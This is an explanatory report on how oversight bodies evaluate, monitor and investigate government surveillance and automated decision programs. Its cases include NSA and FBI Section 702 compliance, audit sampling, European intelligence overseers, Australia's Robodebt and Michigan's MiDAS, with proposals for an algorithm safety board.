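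The department ended the program in November 2019. Two months later the city's inspector general published an advisory on the list and a related model, finding that the risk scores were unreliable, that the department had not trained officers properly, and that it had poor controls over who could see the scores. The models had also used arrests that did not lead to convictions, so people could face consequences for unproven accusations. A model like this can also help create the data that seem to confirm it, because officers may focus more on people with high scores and may then arrest them more often.

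### Comparisons, outcomes and failures

A sound test compares what happened with what would have happened without the program. PCLOB and Anderson had to reconstruct that outcome for each case, while RAND found a comparison group after the pilot had begun. An agency that plans ahead can do better by assigning people or places at random. Chicago could have identified 800 people at high risk and offered help to a randomly chosen half. It could also have tested the predictions before anyone acted on them, by keeping the scores from officers for a year and then checking who had been shot.

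Randomly denying protection to half of a high-risk group raises an ethical objection, though it is weaker when nobody knows whether the program helps or when there are too few staff to reach everyone at once. Terrorist attacks are too rare for a random trial to show whether a program reduces them, but evaluators can still compare methods on smaller tasks. For example, they could look up a random sample of phone numbers both in the bulk database and through ordinary requests to phone companies, then record what each method found and how long it took.

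Evaluators also have to choose an outcome that the program does not produce by itself. Arrests, flags, searches and intelligence reports tend to increase when an agency pays more attention to something. Shootings, confirmed losses from fraud and the results of blind red-team tests are more useful, as long as someone records them the same way with and without the program. Staff opinions are a poor substitute. Grover Whitehurst, a former head of research at the US Department of Education, told the National Research Council's workshop that the department's evaluators had often asked school principals whether federal money had helped them. The answers were generally positive. In 2000, only one of the department's 17 evaluations used random assignment.

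Finally, evaluators need to see failures, including searches that led nowhere, investigations of innocent people, and attacks that the program missed. The agency should record these from the start, because they may be impossible to reconstruct years later. An outside evaluator could then draw a random sample of all searches, so that the agency does not choose its own examples.

Agencies have little reason to test whether their programs work if the results might embarrass them. Whitehurst said that evaluation of education programs improved after Congress created a research institute with some independence from the Department of Education and gave it more money for randomised trials. The department eventually had a list of 70 programs and practices with strong evidence that they helped students.

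## Monitoring a program while it runs

A program can change after reviewers have approved and tested it. Analysts find shortcuts, engineers add features, and staff may read the same rule in different ways. Monitoring compares what people and software do with what the rules allow.

### Logs, automatic checks and human reviewers

Monitoring starts with a log of every database search, which should record who searched, when, for which term, in which data, for what reason and with whose approval. The National Research Council wanted agencies to make these records unalterable, have software analyse them continuously, and build such tools into a program from the start.

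Engineers can make changes to a log easy to detect, although they cannot make a computer file impossible to alter. In one common method, the system calculates a short code, or fingerprint, from each log entry together with the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An outside body that keeps a daily copy of the latest fingerprint can tell that someone has rewritten the log. This method does not reveal a search that the system never logged, or a false reason that an analyst typed in.

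Software can run simple checks on every entry, such as whether the search term has an approval on file, whether the analyst has completed the required training, or whether someone has searched for hundreds of people at once. It is worse at judging whether a written reason justifies a search, so lawyers or auditors read some or all of the entries.

Such reviews can catch misuse quickly. In 2013 the National Security Agency's inspector general told a senator about 12 cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. In one, an analyst looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on the first day with access, and an audit caught it four days later. Another employee had listened to foreign women's phone calls over about five years, and the agency found out only after one of the women became suspicious and told one of the employee's colleagues.

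Agencies may also have to report their own breaches. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), from the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, explains that under Section 702 every identified breach is reported to the FISA court and Congress. The court can then order the agency to delete data, or can limit or end its authority to collect. However, an agency that misunderstands its own system may honestly but wrongly report that it is following the rules, as the NSA did for more than two years.

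### The alert list

The FISA court's standard of reasonable suspicion had applied to searches of the bulk phone records since the program began in May 2006. By then the NSA had an "alert list" of identifiers, such as phone numbers, that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, software compared this list with the incoming call records and notified analysts of any match. The NSA restricted further analysis to identifiers that met the standard, but the daily comparison used the whole list.

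The comparison was itself a search of the records. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list in January 2009, or about 11 per cent, met the standard for such a search, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009).

The court did not know this because the NSA had described the list incorrectly. In August 2006 the agency reported that the list contained 3,980 numbers, that every foreign number met the standard, and that every domestic number either had the court's approval or had been in direct contact with a foreign number that met the standard. An NSA lawyer had drafted this passage and asked colleagues to check that everything in it was "absolutely true." Nobody corrected it, and the agency repeated similar descriptions in every later report until December 2008. The NSA eventually explained that its lawyers and technical staff had understood the report's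 terms differently, and that nobody had a complete technical understanding of the system.

The U.S. government (2009) told the court that the error came to light after Justice Department officials discussed the alert list during a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009. The officials emailed the agency the same day to ask whether they had understood the process correctly. Within a week, the court received notice of a breach.

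The NSA said some of its staff thought the restriction applied only to "archived" data, meaning records already stored in certain databases. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity." Because the NSA decided when to archive the records, this reading would have let it choose whether to follow the rule.

There were other breaches. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records without realising it, using 2,373 foreign identifiers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access to these records deliberately. One analyst then failed to install the new version and searched for five more unapproved identifiers. Even after the change was fully in place, two other analysts used 280 unapproved identifiers. In February 2009, an internal review found a second automated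 tool that had been searching the records with unapproved identifiers since 2006.

Walton concluded that the safeguards had been broken so often that this part of the program "has never functioned effectively." The order of 2 March 2009 let the NSA continue to collect the records, because the government insisted that they were vital to national security, but prohibited almost all use of them:

- Technical staff could use the records only to check the data and to build and test compliance measures.
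- The government had to ask the court's permission for each intelligence search.
- In an emergency that threatened someone's life, the NSA could search first but had to notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day.
- After reviewing the whole system, the government had to report any further breaches, show by sworn statement that its technical fixes had passed tests, and explain the program's value.

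A follow-up order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) still required permission in each case. The court let the NSA decide on individual identifiers again that September, after the agency completed its review.

For almost three years, the judges approved a written description that did not match the system. They had imposed reporting duties and limited who had access, but they relied on the NSA to describe how its software worked. A simple automatic check that compared every identifier the software used with the list of approved ones could have revealed the problem on the first day. The check would have needed to cover automated processes as well as searches that analysts typed in.

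Britain had a similar failure even though its warrants need approval from both a minister and a judge. In 2019 MI5 admitted to its oversight body that it had kept intercepted data in computer systems where it could not guarantee the legal safeguards, including timely deletion. Some staff had known of the risk for years. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully, and that some of its warrants were unlawful because the people who approved them had relied on safeguards that MI5 was not applying.

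### FBI searches for Americans

The foreign communications that agencies collect under Section 702 include messages to and from Americans. Staff at the FBI and three other agencies may search what their agencies have collected for a particular American, for example by name or email address. Officials call this a "U.S. person query," a term that also covers searches for companies. The FBI can search only a small part of the collection, covering about 3 per cent of the people under surveillance in 2025.

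A default software setting contributed to misuse of Section 702 data, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which staff wrote when the board had only one member. FBI staff often search several databases at once. Until the summer of 2021, the software included Section 702 data in these searches unless the user opted out, and many users searched it unintentionally. The FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, according to an encyclopedia article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, including searches for Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the attack on the US Capitol, and donors to a congressional campaign.

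The FBI then reversed the setting, so that users had to choose to include the data. Other reforms followed:

- From June 2021, a lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches. From September 2023 this applied to every batch.
- From 2022, staff needed approval for searches about politicians, journalists and religious figures, and for the first two groups it had to come from the FBI's deputy director.
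- From September 2023, staff had to write down the reason for a search about an American before making it.
- From April 2024, a new law required prior approval of every such search and an audit by the Justice Department within 180 days. It also banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime.

The table shows the FBI's counts for years ending on 30 November. The old method counted repeated searches, while the new one counts each search term once.

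| Year | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | | 57,094 |
| 2024 | | 5,518 |
| 2025 | | 7,413 |

The new method alone lowers the figure for 2022 by about 40 per cent. Neither method counts people, because the FBI may search for one person under a name, a passport number and several email addresses. The figure for 2021 is also unusual, because almost all of that year's searches came from a few large batches in which one user looked for potential victims of a Russian cyber threat to critical infrastructure. The fall from 2021 to 2022 is therefore weak evidence that the reforms worked. The fall of 90 per cent between 2023 and 2024, which followed the stricter approval rules, is better evidence.

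Searches rose by about a third in 2025. The Record reported that an FBI letter telling Congress about the increase did not explain it. PCLOB's staff reported that searches about politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar groups rose from 227 to 839, searches the FBI ran in batches from 673 to 3,486, and searches only for evidence of a crime from 114 to 1,081. The last figure may be too high because the count can include the same term more than once. The FBI said it had to find and disclose more evidence for court cases in 2025, and the 2024 law exempts searches for that purpose from the ban.

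### What a 99.8 per cent compliance rate means

From June 2021 to November 2024, the NSA reported a compliance rate of at least 99.82 per cent in choosing Section 702 targets. The FBI's rate was at least 99.96 per cent. Officials calculate these rates every six months. They count the incidents in which an agency broke the targeting rules, divide the total by the average number of "selectors," such as email addresses and phone numbers, under surveillance during that period, and subtract the result from 100 per cent.

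A rate of 99.82 per cent means 18 incidents for every 10,000 selectors. The published reports do not give the number of selectors, but ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. If each target had one selector throughout the year, that rate would mean about 630 incidents every six months, or about 1,260 a year. The true number could be higher, because one target may use several selectors, or lower, because surveillance of many targets lasts only part of the year.

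The incidents range in seriousness from paperwork errors and late notifications to surveillance of the wrong account and failure to stop surveillance when the law requires it. An incident that exposes one message counts the same as one that exposes thousands, so the rate does not measure how much private information the agency wrongly collected. The rate also includes only the incidents that someone noticed. Justice Department lawyers review the record of every NSA targeting decision, which makes it harder to overlook a poorly justified target, but the record would not necessarily reveal a fault in the software.

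In the year after the April 2024 law, Justice Department auditors found that 98.66 per cent of the FBI's searches about Americans followed all the rules. At the volumes reported for 2024 and 2025, that rate would mean between 70 and 100 improper searches a year. About half would have broken the central rule that a search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, and the rest would have broken procedural rules, such as those on prior approval.

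This rate comes from an audit of every search that the FBI identified as being about an American. A small team can review 7,413 searches a year, or about 140 a week. In 2021, when there were more than three million searches, the auditors had to rely on samples.

### How many records to sample

Suppose that a share *p* of the records in a large log breaks the rules, and that a reviewer reads *n* records chosen at random. Each record has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean. The probability that all *n* are clean, so that the reviewer misses every breach, is therefore:

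(1 − *p*)^*n*

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one breach, the reviewer needs a random sample of ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) cases, where *p* is the proportion of cases that are breaches. This is roughly 3 ÷ *p* when breaches are rare.

| Share of records that break the rules | Chance that a sample of 100 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
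| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 82% | 1,497 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

A clean sample does not prove that there were no breaches. If a reviewer reads 1,500 records and finds nothing wrong, the true breach rate is probably below 0.2 per cent. But 0.2 per cent of the FBI's searches in 2021 would have been about 6,800 searches. This estimate also assumes that the reviewer recognises every breach. A reviewer who recognises only half of them would need to read about 3,000 records to reach the same conclusion.

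The calculation works only if every record has the same chance of selection. Auditors often find it easier to visit a few offices and read many records at each, but they can then miss breaches that are concentrated in one place. Suppose that 50 offices each make 2,000 searches, and that 200 searches are improper, all at one office. The overall rate is 0.2 per cent. An auditor who reads 1,500 records drawn from all the offices has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a breach. An auditor who reads 150 records at each of ten random offices has an 80 per cent chance of missing the office with the breaches.

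The Justice Department used to audit the FBI in much this way. It usually visited 20 to 30 field offices a year and reviewed about 90 days of searches in each, reaching some small offices only once every four years. Breaches of the search rules did cluster. From December 2023 to May 2024, the department found that 5.29 per cent of the searches it reviewed broke the rules, largely because one analyst had misunderstood them. Without that analyst's errors, the rate would have been 1.61 per cent. Batch searches can also produce clusters, because all 50 searches in a batch count as improper if two of the phone numbers fail to meet the standard.

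Reviewers who sample a program's search log cannot find searches that were never logged. From 2014, one of the FBI's main systems let analysts pick one person from a list of a target's contacts and display only that person's communications. The FBI considered this "participants filter" a way of sorting results. Justice Department reviewers noticed it during a visit to a field office in August 2024 and decided six months later that each use was a new search, which needed its own record and, if it concerned an American, prior approval. The FBI switched the filter off and later restored a version that logs every use.

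PCLOB's staff thought the harm to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter almost always showed communications that the analyst's original search had already found. The Justice Department found no sign that anyone had used the filter improperly, but this is weak evidence because the system had kept no record of these searches. The filter was still in use and unlogged for most of the year in which auditors calculated the 98.66 per cent rate. Searches that the FBI wrongly labels as about foreigners also fall outside the full audit, although auditors check a sample of them.

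### Compliance or lost intelligence

Both sides of the dispute over Section 702 cite the fall in FBI searches since 2022. Supporters of the reforms say it shows that the FBI has stopped making unnecessary searches. In April 2024 the FISA court noted that the decline alone indicated less intrusion on Americans' privacy. The Justice Department's inspector general found in October 2025 that the FBI no longer seemed to be making widespread improper searches, as it had a few years earlier.

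PCLOB's staff agreed that compliance had improved but worried that the FBI might be missing threats. Justice Department officials suggested three reasons why FBI staff might avoid a lawful search: the form and approval take time, frequent audits are tiring, and an honest mistake could lead to discipline. The department also had anecdotal evidence that some staff read through the data by hand when a search would have been quicker. If so, the rules were slowing the FBI down without giving Americans more privacy.

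Critics doubt that the published counts of searches are complete. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the actual number may be much higher because the FBI failed to track all searches. The FBI began to count each use of the participants filter in 2025, which supports this objection and may account for part of the rise that year.

The available figures are not enough to settle the dispute. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically studied why searches fell, and the concern about lost intelligence rests mainly on interviews and impressions. An overseer could draw a random sample of recent cases in which the rules would have allowed a search but nobody made one, then have staff make those searches and record how often they found something important. It would also help to know how many searches produced useful intelligence before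 and after the reforms. If that number stayed about the same while the total number of searches fell by 90 per cent, the FBI probably lost little of value.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but surveillance can continue under any court approval still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The FISA court reportedly gave a one-year approval in March, and it keeps its oversight powers until that approval expires. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the Brennan Center puts the end date at 17 March 2027. Without a new law, the government would then generally need a separate court order for each target.

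Some members of both parties want to restore the program before the new Congress takes office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to include it in the annual defense bill, which was still undecided in mid-November. Civil-liberties groups oppose using the defense bill and want any renewal to require a court order before an agency searches for an American's communications. A judge would see the reason for each search beforehand, whereas approvals now come from within the FBI.

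### Overseers who search the systems themselves

Several European overseers can check an agency's work without relying on documents the agency selects for them. The Dutch review committee for the intelligence services, CTIVD, has a legal right of direct access to the agencies' systems. Its staff can therefore look up an operation themselves and compare what happened with what the minister and the approval committee, TIB, allowed. In 2024, CTIVD also gained the power to stop some hacking operations while they are under way.

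CTIVD has enforced limits on how long agencies keep data. Dutch law gave the agencies at most 18 months to assess data collected with their intrusive powers and delete whatever was not relevant. The agencies kept five large datasets beyond that limit by declaring each one relevant as a whole, even though most of the people in them were of no interest. In 2022, after a complaint from the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, CTIVD ruled that this was unlawful and ordered the agencies to delete the datasets.

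Norway's parliamentary oversight committee also searches the services' computer systems during inspections. If it believes that the foreign intelligence service is collecting cable traffic unlawfully, it can ask a court in Oslo to stop the collection and order deletion. Sweden's inspectorate controls the connection itself. It opens cable channels in line with a court's permit, and the signals intelligence agency receives traffic only from those channels. A mistaken description of the agency's software could not give the agency access to a closed channel, but it could still conceal misuse of traffic from an open one.

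Overseers with direct access to a large system may still not know where to look, and may depend on insiders to point them to a possible problem. In 2020 Denmark's intelligence oversight board, which can inspect the services' systems, acted on material from whistleblowers when it accused the military intelligence service of withholding important information and giving the board false information over several years. A government commission rejected the board's criticisms at the end of 2021, so the case does not establish that the service misled anyone.

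These bodies have started to apply the same approach to machine learning. Dutch law makes the heads of the intelligence services responsible for the quality of the algorithms and models their services use, and prohibits action against a person based solely on the results of automated analysis. With direct access to the systems, CTIVD can check compliance with both rules, for example by tracing a decision back to see what evidence analysts had besides a model's output. In Britain, a panel of technical experts that advises the Investigatory Powers Commissioner has published guidance on judging whether the benefits of using an AI tool justify the intrusion on privacy.

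To monitor a model, overseers need a different kind of log from the one they use for analysts' searches. A model may score millions of people without anyone typing in a name, much as the NSA's software compared its alert list with each day's phone records. The log should record the version of the model, the data it received, the score it produced, the threshold for flagging someone and what staff did next. An overseer with direct access could then run the same version on a sample of the same data and check that the scores match.

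## Investigating failures and acting on the findings

Monitoring can establish whether staff and software follow a rule, but if the rule is wrong, an agency can follow it perfectly and still harm thousands of people. Retrospective review starts with the harmful decisions. Investigators can trace them back through the software to the officials who approved it, and work out why nobody stopped the harm. If the law lets investigators compel evidence, they can question those officials under oath and compare the answers with what the officials wrote at the time.

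Investigators examined failures in two automated systems, one in Australia and one in Michigan, that accused people of taking welfare money they were not owed. Neither used machine learning.

### How Robodebt created debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only the total an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services (DHS) used these totals in the program later known as Robodebt. DHS divided a person's yearly income evenly among 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. If the average was higher, DHS asked for an explanation and demanded repayment from anyone who could not provide one.

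Suppose that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) Someone works for half the year at A$1,000 a fortnight, then loses the job, claims the benefit and correctly reports no income:

| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$500 | A$500 |
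| Benefit received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$300 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$200 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment is A$2,600, although the person owes nothing. Averaging can also hide a real debt. If someone on the benefit all year earned A$2,600 in a single fortnight and did not report it, the average would be A$100 a fortnight, which is too low to reduce the benefit.

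Real cases looked much like the example. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes Mr S, a casual security guard who claimed benefits only when he had no work. DHS told him he owed A$3,777.43, but the debt fell to zero after he asked for a reassessment.

DHS had matched its records with tax data since 2004. Each year this produced about 300,000 discrepancies. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so that seemed most serious, and could use legal powers to get payroll records from employers. The new online system was meant to cover all the discrepancies. DHS expected to contact people about 783,000 of them in 2016–17, and left people to find the evidence themselves. Some of the income dated from 2010, but the tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years, and Mr S's employer had gone out of business.

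### What the Ombudsman missed

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began to investigate in January 2017, after a surge of complaints. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, published the findings in April. He criticised DHS for confusing letters that left out the phone number of its compliance helpline, for poor staff training and for demanding old payslips. DHS accepted all eight of his recommendations.

Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time." By that standard, the A$2,600 debt in the example is accurate too, because the software correctly applied its rule to the data it had. Glenn did see part of the danger. He asked whether DHS had modelled how many debts would be overstated, learned that it had not, and suggested testing a sizeable sample.

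Glenn also defended DHS against reports of a 20 per cent error rate. About a fifth of the people DHS contacted turned out to have no debt after explaining the discrepancy, and he thought it reasonable to ask them for an explanation. But the figure included only people who had cleared themselves, so someone who never received the letter or could not find a payslip from 2011 was counted as a debtor.

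The report did not settle whether averaging was legal. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. According to findings that the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the department, did not mention this advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff. The Ombudsman's office later received the advice, along with more favourable advice from 2017 and a false explanation that the 2014 lawyers had considered a different proposal. Officials withheld the 2014 lawyers' instructions, which would have shown that the explanation was false.

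The deception only partly explains the failure. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes a later inquiry's finding that Glenn took none of the possible steps to get the legal question resolved and left out a draft passage about it. The inquiry concluded that his investigation "did more harm than good" because supporters of the program could use it to deflect criticism. DHS had paused the system in January to fix problems and resumed it after his report.

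Members of another oversight body, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, had found the fault and repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Their first-level decisions were generally unpublished, and DHS could correct one person's debt while still using the method on everyone else.

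### What the Royal Commission could do

In August 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, a temporary public inquiry that can summon witnesses and demand documents. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it. By the time she reported in July 2023, the commission had issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, received more than 958,000 documents, and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

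With this evidence Holmes could trace the failure back to before the program started. In March 2015 a cabinet committee approved the program based on a proposal that mentioned neither the averaging nor the advice that averaging was unlawful. Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, knew about both and was central to drafting the proposal's wording. Holmes found that the program had broken the law on calculating income and frequently produced wrong results. In the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, she called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal," a passage that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted.

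Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In 2026 it found that Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister at the time of the proposal and later prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, partly because their most important admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial. Compulsory questioning therefore helped establish what had happened but did little to get anyone punished. In Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 from her bank account to the program, called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising."

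The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of them about oversight bodies. It recommended that heads of departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with the department under investigation. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level decisions. It asked the government to make algorithms available to independent experts and to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

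### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage records and sent claimants questions about any discrepancy. It could then issue a fraud finding without human involvement, even if the claimant had never answered. The state demanded the benefits back, with penalties of up to four times the amount.

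According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and the state found that 93 per cent of those it reviewed were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's 2016 review covered just over 20,000 cases, all decided by the software alone. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a separate figure for cases in which staff had some involvement.

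| Fraud findings examined | Share overturned |
|---|---|
| Cases the software decided alone | 93% |
| Cases with some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | 47.5% (6,872 of 14,454) |
| Cases that claimants appealed | 92% |

If every overturned finding was a mistake, 7 per cent of the findings made by the software alone were correct, compared with about 52 per cent of those involving staff. The difference may come partly from the kind of cases staff handled, so it does not show how many errors they caught. An overturned finding does not prove that the claimant was honest. In 72 per cent of the reversals of findings involving staff, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter. It reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Some of those people may have claimed benefits while working, but the agency lacked adequate evidence of it.

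This was nearly the same mistake as in Australia. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $460 every week, including the weeks on benefits.

Claimants appealed, and their lawyers noticed the pattern of errors and sued in federal court in 2015. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor reported in early 2016 that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings had held up, and then that the agency had not notified people properly, so many missed the deadline to appeal. The US Department of Labor prohibited this use of averaged wages. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that victims could seek damages from the state, which agreed to pay $20 million.

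In both places the central error was a division that anyone could do by hand. Glenn's staff had even examined the rules in the Australian software, but they failed to ask whether those rules measured what the law required. Both agencies also treated a lack of response as evidence, so wrong decisions looked uncontested.

### A safety board for algorithms

Ben Shneiderman proposed a permanent National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). According to Quartz, the board would review how algorithms work, investigate failures and inform the public about them. Shneiderman said in Science Friday's *Can You Hold an Algorithm Accountable?* that anyone should be able to read the board's reviews and their recommendations, as with the NTSB.

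Shneiderman returned to the idea in a 2023 essay, citing the 2018 and 2019 crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners as an example of the harm bad algorithms can do. Faulty sensor readings had led the planes' software to push their noses down repeatedly, and 346 people died. According to Maryland Today, he also asked whether existing bodies could do some of the work. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration might oversee algorithms in their own fields, accounting firms might audit them, and insurers might offer guidance as they do for safer buildings.

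The NTSB cannot fine an airline or ground a plane. Its influence comes largely from rules about evidence:

- Airlines must report accidents immediately, and the NTSB must investigate civil aviation accidents whether or not anyone complains.
- Aircraft carry recorders, and investigators can secure the wreckage and issue subpoenas.
- Manufacturers and airlines supply technical experts, but the NTSB leads the investigation and excludes their lawyers and insurers.
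- Investigators look for a probable cause instead of deciding who is legally liable, and nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.
- The NTSB is separate from the Department of Transportation, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline.

The last point would have mattered in Australia, where the failure involved two departments and the Ombudsman. The NTSB's independence has become less secure. The law allows the president to dismiss its members only for cause, but President Trump dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and *Trump v. Slaughter* has since made such protections doubtful.

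The analogy with air crashes is weakest at the start of an investigation, because wrongful flags are harder to detect. Everyone knows when an airliner has crashed, and the authorities can compare the number of crashes with the number of flights. A wrongful flag may look like an ordinary debt letter, and the person who receives it may pay or assume that the government is right. Like the New York agency that enforces the law on hiring software, an algorithms board that waited for complaints would miss most failures and have no reliable count of errors.

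Incentives also differ. An airline loses a plane, passengers and business in a crash, whereas Robodebt's false positives initially looked like savings because Australia's government collected more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people through the program.

A board could partly make up for this by looking for failures itself. It could require agencies to report how often tribunals overturn automated decisions and open an investigation above a set rate, which would have triggered an early investigation of MiDAS. The board could also establish the facts for a random sample of flagged people, including those who never replied. When investigators find a faulty rule in software, they can often identify everyone it affected, if the agency has kept its records.

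The United States has tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, established in 2022, brought together officials and industry experts to study major hacking incidents. In 2024 it published a report that severely criticized Microsoft's security after Chinese hackers had read US officials' email. But the board belonged to the Department of Homeland Security and had no subpoena power. In January 2025 the department dismissed its members while they were investigating the hacking of US phone companies. A California law passed later that year requires developers of the most capable AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, but it did not create a board to investigate them.

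### Getting agencies to act

Once investigators have published their findings, the agency still has to change something. Overseers and legislators have several ways to press it:

| Method | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt | DHS improved its letters and resumed averaging |
| Deadline for a response | The US Department of Transportation has 90 days to answer an NTSB recommendation | It can refuse but must give reasons |
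| Tracking of recommendations | The Ombudsman's 2019 follow-up | DHS had made progress on all eight recommendations and was still averaging |
| Funding cut-off | Congress's ban on Total Information Awareness | Much of the research moved to another agency |
| Court order | A 2019 challenge to a single Robodebt debt | The government conceded that the debt was invalid |

A deadline prevents an agency from ignoring a report, but the agency can meet it with a polite refusal. The NTSB therefore publicly classifies each reply as acceptable or unacceptable and keeps the recommendation open. Agencies carry out about three quarters of GAO's recommendations within four years, according to GAO's tracking, though that figure counts a new form and a redesigned program equally.

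Tracking whether recommendations are carried out cannot correct a recommendation that missed the problem. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019), by then Michael Manthorpe, was pleased to find "significant progress" in making Robodebt more usable, transparent and fair. Five months later the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with the law.

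Funding conditions can work well before a program starts, as the security repairs to Secure Flight showed. But they are a crude response to a past failure, because cutting off money does not compensate the people harmed.

Courts eventually ended Robodebt, although the government tried to avoid a ruling. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in early 2019, DHS recalculated it as zero, which left her with little to sue over. Another recipient, Deanna Amato, continued with her own case, and in November 2019 the government agreed to court orders declaring that her debt had no valid basis (Ombudsman report, quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw, 2021). The orders covered only Amato, but the reasoning applied to every debt based on averaged income. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced all such debts to zero, and Morrison apologised, according to APRA (2024), Australia's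 financial regulator.

The Royal Commission then gave the victims new evidence of what officials had known. Their lawyers used it to seek more compensation, and the government agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. A court approved the settlement in June 2026, and by then the program had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government also planned to exempt about 125,000 people's compensation from tax and income tests.

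The court cases achieved what the Ombudsman's report had not, but only after the program had run for four years. They also depended on people who knew about their debts and found lawyers. Someone flagged by a secret counterterrorism program would have neither advantage, which is why Congress tried to make agencies disclose such programs.

### The 2007 reporting act

The Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007 requires every federal agency that uses or develops data mining to report to Congress each year and make the report public. Senator Russ Feingold had introduced the bill with Total Information Awareness in mind. For each program, the agency must describe:

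- the goals, technology and data sources
- the basis for treating a pattern as a sign of terrorism or crime
- how well the program works or is likely to work
- its effects on privacy and civil liberties
- the laws that apply and the procedures for protecting people and correcting errors.

Secret or commercially sensitive details can go in an annex that only Congress sees.

The US Code's *Federal agency data mining reporting* (2021) defines data mining as pattern-based analysis of databases to find signs of terrorist or criminal activity. This is much narrower than the definition the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee used in 2004. It excludes searches that start from a particular person or group, so the National Security Agency's searches of bulk phone records, which began with a suspect's number, would not have counted. It also excludes programs whose only purpose is to detect fraud,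 waste or abuse in a government program. A federal version of Robodebt or MiDAS could therefore have operated without appearing in any of these reports.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) initially listed three programs, according to KDnuggets' *Department of Homeland Security data mining report to Congress*. One assessed travellers and cargo crossing the border, another looked for irregularities in trade data, and the third assessed air freight. DHS stated that none of them made decisions about individuals without human evaluation.

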